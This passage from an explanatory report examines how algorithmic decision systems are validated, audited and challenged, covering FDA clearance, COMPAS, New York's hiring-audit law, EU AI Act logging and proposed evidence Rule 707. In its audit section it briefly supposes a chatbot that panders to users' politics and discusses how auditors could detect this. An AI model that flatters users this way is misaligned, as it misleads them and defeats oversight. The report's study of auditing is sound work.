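The FDA, by contrast, reviews evidence before a manufacturer can sell a device. The amount of evidence it requires depends on the device's risk. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A manufacturer of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

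Showing that a device is equivalent to an older one does not show that it benefits patients. The FDA may clear a program that finds as many suspicious areas on mammograms as an older program without a trial like MASAI, and the older program may never have had one either. Manufacturers often test 510(k) devices on stored images with known diagnoses, which measures the software's accuracy but not how doctors use it.

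Software also changes more often than most medical equipment. A manufacturer normally has to file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

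For instance, the maker of a retinal screening program might plan to retrain it every year on photographs from new cameras. The plan could require testing each new version at clinics that supplied no training data, and allow its release only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 85%. The maker would need a new set of test photographs each year. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker needs no new submission to release a version that passes. The AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but under the FDA's process the regulator has agreed to the tests.

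Patients and hospitals often cannot see how good the evidence for an AI device was. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. The summaries for 59 did not give the number of patients or images tested, and those for 93 did not report testing at more than one site. The FDA may have seen evidence it did not publish, so some devices may have been tested more thoroughly than their summaries show. But a hospital that wants to know whether a device was tested on patients like its own has to rely on public information or get more from the manufacturer.

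The problem seems to have continued. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported finding no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices (43%).

### Voluntary guidance

Any organisation, including those outside these regimes, can adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Its MEASURE 2.5 section covers showing that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. Mukundan and colleagues point out that NIST's accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and warns about proxies for qualities such as honesty and "hireability". NIST also recommends consulting experts in the field and planning what to do when someone uses a system outside the conditions it was tested in. This guidance is voluntary, but it is more explicit than the AI Act about what validity means.

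Medical researchers have developed more detailed tools, such as TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for reports of studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe where the data came from, how they defined the outcome and handled missing values, and how well the model performed. Readers need a separate tool to judge the quality of a study.

PROBAST+AI, a review tool published in 2025, has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The original PROBAST already asked whether the definition of the outcome excluded the predictors. A reviewer of the first Epic sepsis model would have had to consider that question carefully, since Epic used clinicians' orders to date the onset of sepsis. Both tools are designed for healthcare, but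 a benefits agency or a lender could ask a vendor most of the same questions.

### Should the law set a number?

The strongest reason to leave thresholds out of general laws is that the same number means different things in different uses. If a law required 95% accuracy, the benefits agency could comply by flagging nobody. If it instead required at least half of all alerts to be correct, the revised Epic sepsis model would have failed at all four health systems that tested it. Such a model could still be useful if an alert takes a nurse a few minutes to check and a missed case can kill. A fraud screen with half of its alerts correct would pass, even though half the people who lost their benefits because of it would be honest.

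Mukundan and colleagues also reject a universal accuracy threshold. They propose that assessors set the standard of evidence for each claim, before testing where possible, based on how serious the errors are, who suffers from them, whether anyone can reverse them and what alternatives exist. A fixed threshold would also encourage providers to choose easy test cases or a convenient reference standard.

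The first argument against pure process rules is that they let companies set their own limits. Suppose two companies sell identical fraud screens with a false positive rate of 10%. One sets its maximum at 12% and passes, while the other sets it at 8% and fails. The stricter company is worse off for having taken the duty seriously. An authority could object that 12% was not "appropriate", but it would find little in the law to support this. Once the accuracy standards are in force, a company that complies with them will also benefit from the presumption of conformity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in other parts of Article 15.

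Setting thresholds for particular uses avoids much of this difficulty. Before the trial of the retinopathy system, the researchers set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. The targets made sense because experts could check every result and it was clear that a positive result would lead to an eye examination, not surgery.

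A regulator that sets a threshold must also decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. The measured sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the target. If the regulator had required the whole interval to be above 85%, meeting that requirement would have taken either a better system or many more patients with the disease.

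Regulators could take the same approach to benefit fraud by setting, for example, a maximum false positive rate for each action a flag can trigger, with a much lower limit for stopping payments than for sending a letter. Doing this for every high-risk use would take years. In the meantime, requiring providers to publish the thresholds they chose, with their reasons, would let buyers and authorities notice when one company's standard is much looser than another's.

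### Assurance cases and the Validity Case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test result. Engineers have long written such arguments about the safety of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

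Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review concluded three years later that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Mukundan and colleagues propose the Validity Case, which applies a similar method to the claims an institution makes about people. For each claim, the institution explains what the claim means, how it produced the labels, what might undermine the conclusion and why the evidence applies to the people concerned. It then states what actions the claim justifies, who must answer a challenge and what would make it stop. The provider supplies evidence about the software in general, and the deployer must justify using it locally. An assessor judges each point separately,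 so that strong evidence on one cannot hide a serious gap in another.

The assessor can reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but lacks evidence, the institution must gather more evidence, narrow the use or do without the system. The third possible finding is that the evidence supports a limited use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its reliance on the claim and review past decisions.

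Suppose the benefits agency first claims that "30% of flagged claimants have committed fraud", and wants to use this to stop payments. The assessor asks how investigators decided what counted as fraud. In a blind re-examination of the 400 flagged claims that investigators labelled fraudulent, experienced staff conclude that 100 of the claimants misread the form. The agency's wording is therefore wrong, because about 30% of the 1,350 flagged claims contained a false statement, but only 300 (22%) were fraudulent.

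Next, the assessor considers what the corrected claim can support. A one-in-five chance of fraud may justify a polite letter asking for payslips, which takes an honest person an hour to answer, but it cannot justify stopping that person's income. The assessor approves the letters for version 4 of the screen and for the agency's own region. People with irregular earnings need a separate figure because far fewer of the flags on them are correct. The agency must build these limits into its software, for instance by removing the stop-payment button from the page where caseworkers see a flag. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit mentioned only in technical documents may have little effect on what staff do.

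A year later, the law on undeclared earnings changes, and some of the screen's warning signs no longer indicate fraud, so an assumption behind the claim has failed. The agency stops using the flags, finds everyone it flagged since the change and reviews any decision that followed. It also corrects their records and tells any other office that received those records. Claimants don't have to complain first, or even know that the screen flagged them.

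This is still a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say its effectiveness also needs testing. Two assessors might reach different findings on the same evidence, or an agency might learn to fill in the document without changing its decisions. A fair test would give several assessors the same cases, measure how often they agree, and check whether people who were wrongly flagged get their decisions corrected. The assessors would also need access to the agency's data, knowledge of benefits law and enough independence to refuse approval, none of which the Act's internal control procedure guarantees.

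## What can an audit find, and what can it miss?

In an audit, someone other than the developers examines a system against stated criteria. The findings depend mostly on what the auditor is allowed to see. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably. Customers therefore learn little from a vendor's claim that its system was audited unless the vendor also says what the auditor did.

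An auditor's access also depends on who commissions the audit. Journalists and researchers can audit a system without its owner's permission, but they usually have to rely on public records or what the system returns to ordinary users. An auditor hired by the vendor or the deployer sees what the contract allows. A public authority may have the power to demand more access.

| Access | What the auditor does | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
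|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submits invented cases and compares the outputs | Reactions to details that should not matter | Error rates on real cases, wrong labels, rare failures |
| Records of real decisions | Compares past scores with outcomes, group by group | Unequal error rates in actual use | Wrong labels, outcomes nobody recorded, causes |
| Model, data and documents | Checks how the developers built and tested the system | Leakage, a poor target, selective reporting | What staff do with the output |

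### Queries only

Suppose an auditor suspects that the benefits agency's fraud screen treats people with irregular earnings differently. The auditor writes 1,000 claims with regular earnings, copies each one, and changes only the pattern of pay, keeping the yearly total the same. The agency runs all 2,000 through a test copy of the screen. In 80 pairs the screen flags both versions, in 210 only the irregular one, and in 10 only the regular one. Changing the pattern of pay raised the share of flagged claims from 9% to 29%, and a split of 210 to 10 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

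The auditor now knows that the screen reacts to irregular earnings, but not whether that reaction is wrong. The test can't measure the false positive rate because nobody can investigate an invented claim. Changing one fact at a time can also miss bias that operates through a proxy. If the auditor tests for ethnic bias by swapping surnames but leaves the postcodes unchanged, a screen that uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity will pass.

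Rare failures are even harder to find. If one claim in 10,000 contains a combination of facts that makes the screen fail badly, 3,000 randomly chosen queries have only a 26% chance of including such a claim.

### Records of real decisions: the COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published the best-known audit based on records, an analysis of COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. The journalists did not have the formula. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then matched the scores with criminal records and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years. They treated a medium or high score (5 to 10 on a ten-point scale) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

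| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as risky. White defendants were more likely to have been scored as low risk and then reoffend.

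Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied in July that ProPublica had compared the wrong figures. The company considered the last row, where the two groups are close, the relevant one because a judge sees a score and does not know who will reoffend. Northpointe said that one should expect the gap in false positive rates when one group has a higher rate of reoffending.

Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records. Later that year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity that connects their figures:

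false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate),

where p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and the miss rate is the share of true cases that the tool does not flag. It follows from the definitions alone and holds for any tool that gives a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, and since these make up 60% of its flags, it must also flag about 233 people who do not reoffend. That is 47% of the other 500. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 who do not, or 20%. In the formula,

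- base rate 50%: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.7 = 47%
- base rate 30%: (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.7 = 20%.

No developer can remove this gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless the tool produces no false positives or flags nobody who reoffends. A court could use a stricter threshold for the first group. If that cut the group's false positive rate to 20% and raised its miss rate to 50%, the tool would flag 250 reoffenders and 100 others. A flag would then be right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

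The identity explains the disagreement, but neither it nor the records can settle which measure a court should equalise. Someone who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, and a judge interpreting a score about the predictive value. Both analyses also took the recorded outcomes as correct. The base rates came from charges, so some of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing, which the records cannot confirm or rule out.

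In 2019 Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had applied the two-year cut-off in its audit wrongly to people who reoffended, and so kept too many of them in the data. This made the base rates and predictive values too high but did not affect the false positive and miss rates. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, which few commercial auditors do.

### Model, data and documents

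An auditor with full access to the fraud screen would first check the documents to see what the label "fraudulent" covers. If it includes people who misread a form, the auditor has found a fault that no number of queries would reveal. Next, the auditor would check the input fields and the split between training and test data for leakage. The auditor can then rerun the developers' test and ask for the results of every test they ran, including any left out of the report.

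This kind of audit would probably have caught the flaw in ImpactPro quickly, because the developers' records would have listed health spending as the target. But it would not show whether caseworkers dismiss the fraud screen's false flags.

### Is query access enough?

Most outside audits of advanced AI systems have relied on queries. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries are not enough. There are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect the result. Queries also test the system as a whole, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter is catching its bad outputs. The audited organisation may also influence what the auditor sees.

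An auditor with access to a model's internal numbers can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input and follow those changes towards a failure, which is much faster than searching blindly. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The only evidence against this that queries can supply is conversations in which the chatbot does not seem to pander. Showing that the model's internal state carries no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal states are imperfect. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and internal test results, partly so that auditors can concentrate on what the developers did not test.

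One argument against deeper access is that it costs more and puts secrets at risk. Google, lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a more careful case for queries. It argues that an auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly, that the answers show how the system would behave in practice, and that query access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest.

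Organisations can protect secrets in several ways. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites, or send their analyses to the developer's servers without copying the model. They can also write their tests on mock data and have the developer run them on the real data. This last method would suit the benefits agency, whose files contain claimants' bank records. None of these methods is foolproof. For example, an auditor might be able to reconstruct the model from some combinations of its internal numbers.

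How much access an auditor should seek depends on the system. A fraud screen with a few dozen inputs has little internal structure to examine, and an auditor would probably learn more from its labels and test records than from its weights. There is more reason to examine the internals of a language model that reads resumes, since its possible inputs include any text an applicant might write.

### New York City's bias audits

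New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require audits of commercial decision software. Since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

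The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a warning level, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with it while publishing a ratio of 0.3.

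If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, but 80 of the top 100 are men. The audit's impact ratio would be 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, it selects 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. Before the law took effect, Filippi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that the metrics the city was then proposing for scores could underestimate bias.

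The ratio also contains no information about who can do the job. An employer could replace its software with a lottery that picks one applicant in five. With 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, the impact ratio would almost certainly be above 0.9, although the lottery has no validity at all. With only 50 applicants in each group, the same lottery would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time, by chance alone. The test can therefore approve a useless tool and raise an alarm about an even-handed one. (Whether a hiring tool measures what the job requires is a matter of construct validity, which the law does not ask auditors to check.)

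Some published audits have examined something close to the lottery. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real decisions, and Gerchick and colleagues found an audit in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

### What the published audits contain

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions, so one that gives a score and an interview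 equal weight could conclude that it needs no audit.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Because employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them, the published audits may show better results than the unpublished ones would.

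Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example of 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

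Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions, even if its cut-off score is much stricter than the other employers'. Some auditors still drew firm conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

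### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

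Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires.) The department promised to improve its handling of complaints, consult the city's technology office and check that audits are renewed every year. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

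Enforcement may become stricter. In autumn 2026, the department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an approach to AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not make the impact ratio a better measure.

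### Compliance records and evidence of performance

An employer can use its published annual audit to prove that it followed the procedure, but not that its tool is fair. Some vendors have presented compliance as proof of fairness, and employers may be tempted to do the same. Lin and colleagues describe the general mistake as treating data collected for compliance or monitoring as if they were designed to evaluate performance.

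Their main example is the "disengagement" reports that companies testing self-driving cars have had to file in California, which record how often the automated system was switched off during a test. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests in a crowded city centre, even if its system is worse and both companies report accurately. California's motor vehicle department says the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

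The table applies the distinction to three kinds of record.

| Record | What it can prove | What would show performance |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor calculated the impact ratios this year | The employer met part of its duty under the law | How well the people the tool selects do the job, compared with those it would reject |
| A caseworker approved every flag before payments stopped | Someone gave approval | The share of false flags that caseworkers dismissed |
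| A company filed its disengagement report | The company met its reporting duty | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers on similar roads |

Compliance records are still useful. A missing approval shows that the agency broke its own rules, and a sudden rise in disengagements can alert engineers to a fault. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators first decide what claim they want to make and write down the evidence it needs before looking at the available data. This "evaluation contract" would state the ability in question, the number of opportunities to fail, the conditions the claim covers, how events get into the records and who controls access to them. The paper does not test the contract on a real system.

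Starting with the claim also affects what an organisation has to record. If the benefits agency logs only approvals, auditors can't later work out how often caseworkers corrected the screen.

### Independent auditors

The organisation that operates a system usually has the best data about it, but also the strongest interest in a favourable result. Lin and colleagues do not think excluding the operator solves this problem, because outsiders often lack the data for a meaningful test. They recommend openness about methods, controlled access to data and independent replication.

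A similar conflict arises when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose a tool should fail, but each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company hires five auditors whose mistakes are independent and publishes only the best report, it has a 67% chance of getting a pass. Gerchick and colleagues call for rules against such "opinion shopping" and suggest licensing or accrediting auditors. They would also require employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and require the agency to keep every audit on a public website. Registration alone would not reveal the four discarded reports, so a company would also have to declare each audit when it hires the auditor.

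Financial auditing offers a partial model for auditing AI systems. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts conflicts of interest among auditors of public companies, and an oversight board sets common standards for their work. Bank regulators also expect "effective challenge" from the people who validate models. But financial auditors can check against detailed accounting rules, while AI auditors often have to choose their own criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) aims to fill this gap by setting criteria in advance. For Local Law 144, it adds checks on the organisation's governance and risk assessment, and treats both as necessary for calculating impact ratios rigorously.

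US lawmakers have proposed broader duties. The *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in the House of Representatives, covers "consequential actions", which include hiring, pay, dismissal and school admissions. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a draft of the Act required at least six types of assessment. Developers and deployers would first judge whether harm was plausible. Many of the assessments would be outside audits that go to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days. The regulator would therefore receive the results directly, whereas researchers in New York had to search employers' websites for them.

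According to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026), two California legislators announced in June 2026 that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together and set standards for independent assessments of AI systems. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but cautions that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to construct. Accreditation can make auditors more competent and less dependent on their clients, but it cannot fix a poor criterion. An accredited auditor who applied New York's test correctly would still report good ratios for a lottery with enough entrants.

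## How is test evidence used when a decision is challenged?

Suppose a lender refuses a loan in March and the applicant complains in November. An audit of the lender's model cannot settle her complaint, because it covers thousands of decisions and she disputes only one. Whoever reviews the complaint needs the lender's records to work out what it did with her application in March.

### Reconstructing one refused loan

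The applicant's file still listed a car loan she had repaid. The lender therefore calculated her debt payments as 45% of her income instead of 20%, and estimated her risk of default at 14%, above its limit of 10%. Since March, the lender has corrected her file, replaced Version 3 of its model with Version 4 and raised its limit to 12%.

| Record | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
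| Inputs as they stood in March | Did the lender use the right facts? | The corrected file says 20%, so the mistake is invisible |
| Model version | Which formula produced the estimate? | Version 4 may give a different estimate from the same facts |
| Threshold | Was she over the limit in force at the time? | The lender may judge March's decision by November's limit |
| Output | Did the model really return 14%? | Nobody can compare a rerun with the original |
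| Human action | Did a loan officer consider her case, or only confirm the result? | The lender cannot show that anyone could have changed the outcome |
| Test report for Version 3 on personal loans | How often was the model wrong about people like her? | The lender can offer only results for another version or product |

With all six records, the lender can do much of the check in minutes. It runs the March inputs through Version 3 and gets 14% again, which confirms how the refusal came about. It then corrects the debt figure to 20% and gets 7%, which shows that the applicant was refused the loan because of the wrong figure.

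Incomplete records can make the same mistake look harmless. Suppose the lender kept the March inputs but deleted Version 3 and did not record the old limit. With the wrong debt figure, Version 4 estimates her risk at 11%, below the new limit of 12%. The lender might conclude that the mistake made no difference because she would have got the loan even with it. If the lender instead kept Version 3 but overwrote the March inputs, a rerun gives 7%, and nobody can tell why the lender refused her.

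Decisions made with a language model require fuller records, because running the model again may produce a different answer. An employer that uses one to screen resumes should keep the resume, the exact instructions, the settings and the complete response.

Even if every fact in her file was right, the applicant might argue that the model overestimates the risk for people in new jobs. The lender's lottery test can help settle this only if the lender kept each borrower's outcome and job history.

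### What the EU AI Act requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, the logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender's log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack information needed to reconstruct a particular refusal of credit.

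Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep them under the record-keeping rules for financial services. A lender outside those rules could have deleted the applicant's logs by November if it kept them only for the minimum period. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result.

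The Act requires the provider to include dated and signed test reports in its technical documentation and keep them for ten years after the system goes on the market. A report on Version 3 could therefore be kept more than nine years longer than the log of the decision it would help to explain. These duties, like the testing duties, apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

The applicant also has to request an explanation from the deployer, which must answer under Article 86 but may know the least about the system. The provider holds the test data and perhaps the old versions of the model. It must give the deployer instructions that state the system's accuracy, and show regulators its documentation if they ask. The Act does not give a refused applicant a general right to see the test reports.

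A lender that buys its system from another company can use the purchase contract to secure much of the evidence and help it would need if a decision is challenged. It should ask for a version number on every output, test results for each group of borrowers, access to retired versions and help in answering challenges. Without these terms, the lender may have to defend a decision using evidence that belongs to the vendor.

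### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Even with complete records, the applicant has to trust the lender, which could have applied a stricter limit to her and changed the log after she complained. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argues that organisations should be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed one procedure in advance, applied it to everyone, and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person.

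Their method starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before it accepts applications, the lender calculates

c = H(policy, r),

where the policy includes the model and the threshold, r is a secret random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one character of the policy would change the code completely, and finding another policy with the same code is practically impossible. The lender publishes c. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely policies and checking whether the codes match.

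If the applicant sues, the lender can show the policy and r to the judge, who recalculates c and compares it with the published code. The lender can also prove that it followed the policy without showing the policy to anyone. For each applicant, it commits to the inputs and output and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the committed policy turns those inputs into that output. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the policy. These proofs need much more computing than the decision itself, which matters little for a short credit formula but a great deal for a large language model.

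Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. The published code might not be the code the organisation ran, and may be too complicated for anyone to predict its behaviour. Publication could also help people cheat, for example by showing them how to avoid a tax audit.

Lotteries need a further safeguard, because an official could rerun the draw until a preferred person wins. The organisation can prevent this by committing to a secret number before the draw and combining it with a random number that others generate in public. In 2011, the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because a programming error meant that about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days. A procedure that outsiders could check would have made the error easier to find.

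A decision can meet the standard of procedural regularity even when the rule is unfair or its inputs are wrong. The lender could prove that it applied Version 3 correctly to a debt figure of 45%, although the real figure was 20%. ImpactPro could have passed the same check while using health spending to measure every patient's need.

### Expert evidence in US courts

To decide whether a jury may hear about a model's output, a US judge usually starts with the rules on expert witnesses. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Some state courts still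 use the general acceptance test from *Frye* (1923).

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The last two requirements resemble what PCAST calls foundational validity and validity as applied.

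Suppose prosecutors charge a claimant with fraud and want to tell the jury that the benefits agency's screen flagged her. If a statistician testifies about the flag, the judge can ask how the agency tested the screen and whether the test included people with irregular earnings. The statistician would have to admit that only 12% of flags on such people were correct. If the prosecutors instead call a clerk who entered the claim and printed the result, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies, because the clerk offers no opinion and knows nothing about error rates.

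The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that advises the federal judiciary on those rules, explains why other rules may not fill this gap. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. A party can authenticate a computer's output with a certificate instead of a witness, but that does not establish that the output is reliable.

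### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707. Under the 2025 version, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence would be expert testimony when given by a person. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments." The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

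By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) doubted that judges would apply the rule as narrowly as the committee intended. It pointed out that a mercury thermometer, the committee's example of a simple scientific instrument, does not produce machine-generated evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but warned that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared the rule would give lawyers a recognised way to present AI output without an expert.

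In May 2026, the committee considered three redrafts, which differed mainly in when they required an expert.

| Draft | Expert to show the judge that the output is reliable | Expert in front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Version One | Always | Not required |
| Version Two | Ordinarily, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances | Not required |
| Version Three | Always | Always |

Members preferred Version Two. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

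Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should usually consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can access it. They should also consider which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A company with poor logs might therefore be unable to use its own model's output as evidence.

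### Do courts need a new rule?

The Department of Justice told the committee it would prefer no Rule 707. It argued that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence, and that the problem had not yet come up in court. In testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

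Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that a copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but said it should face a stricter test if someone uses an AI tool to infer from it who is connected to whom. Both accounts could be true, since most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and leave no published ruling on the evidence.

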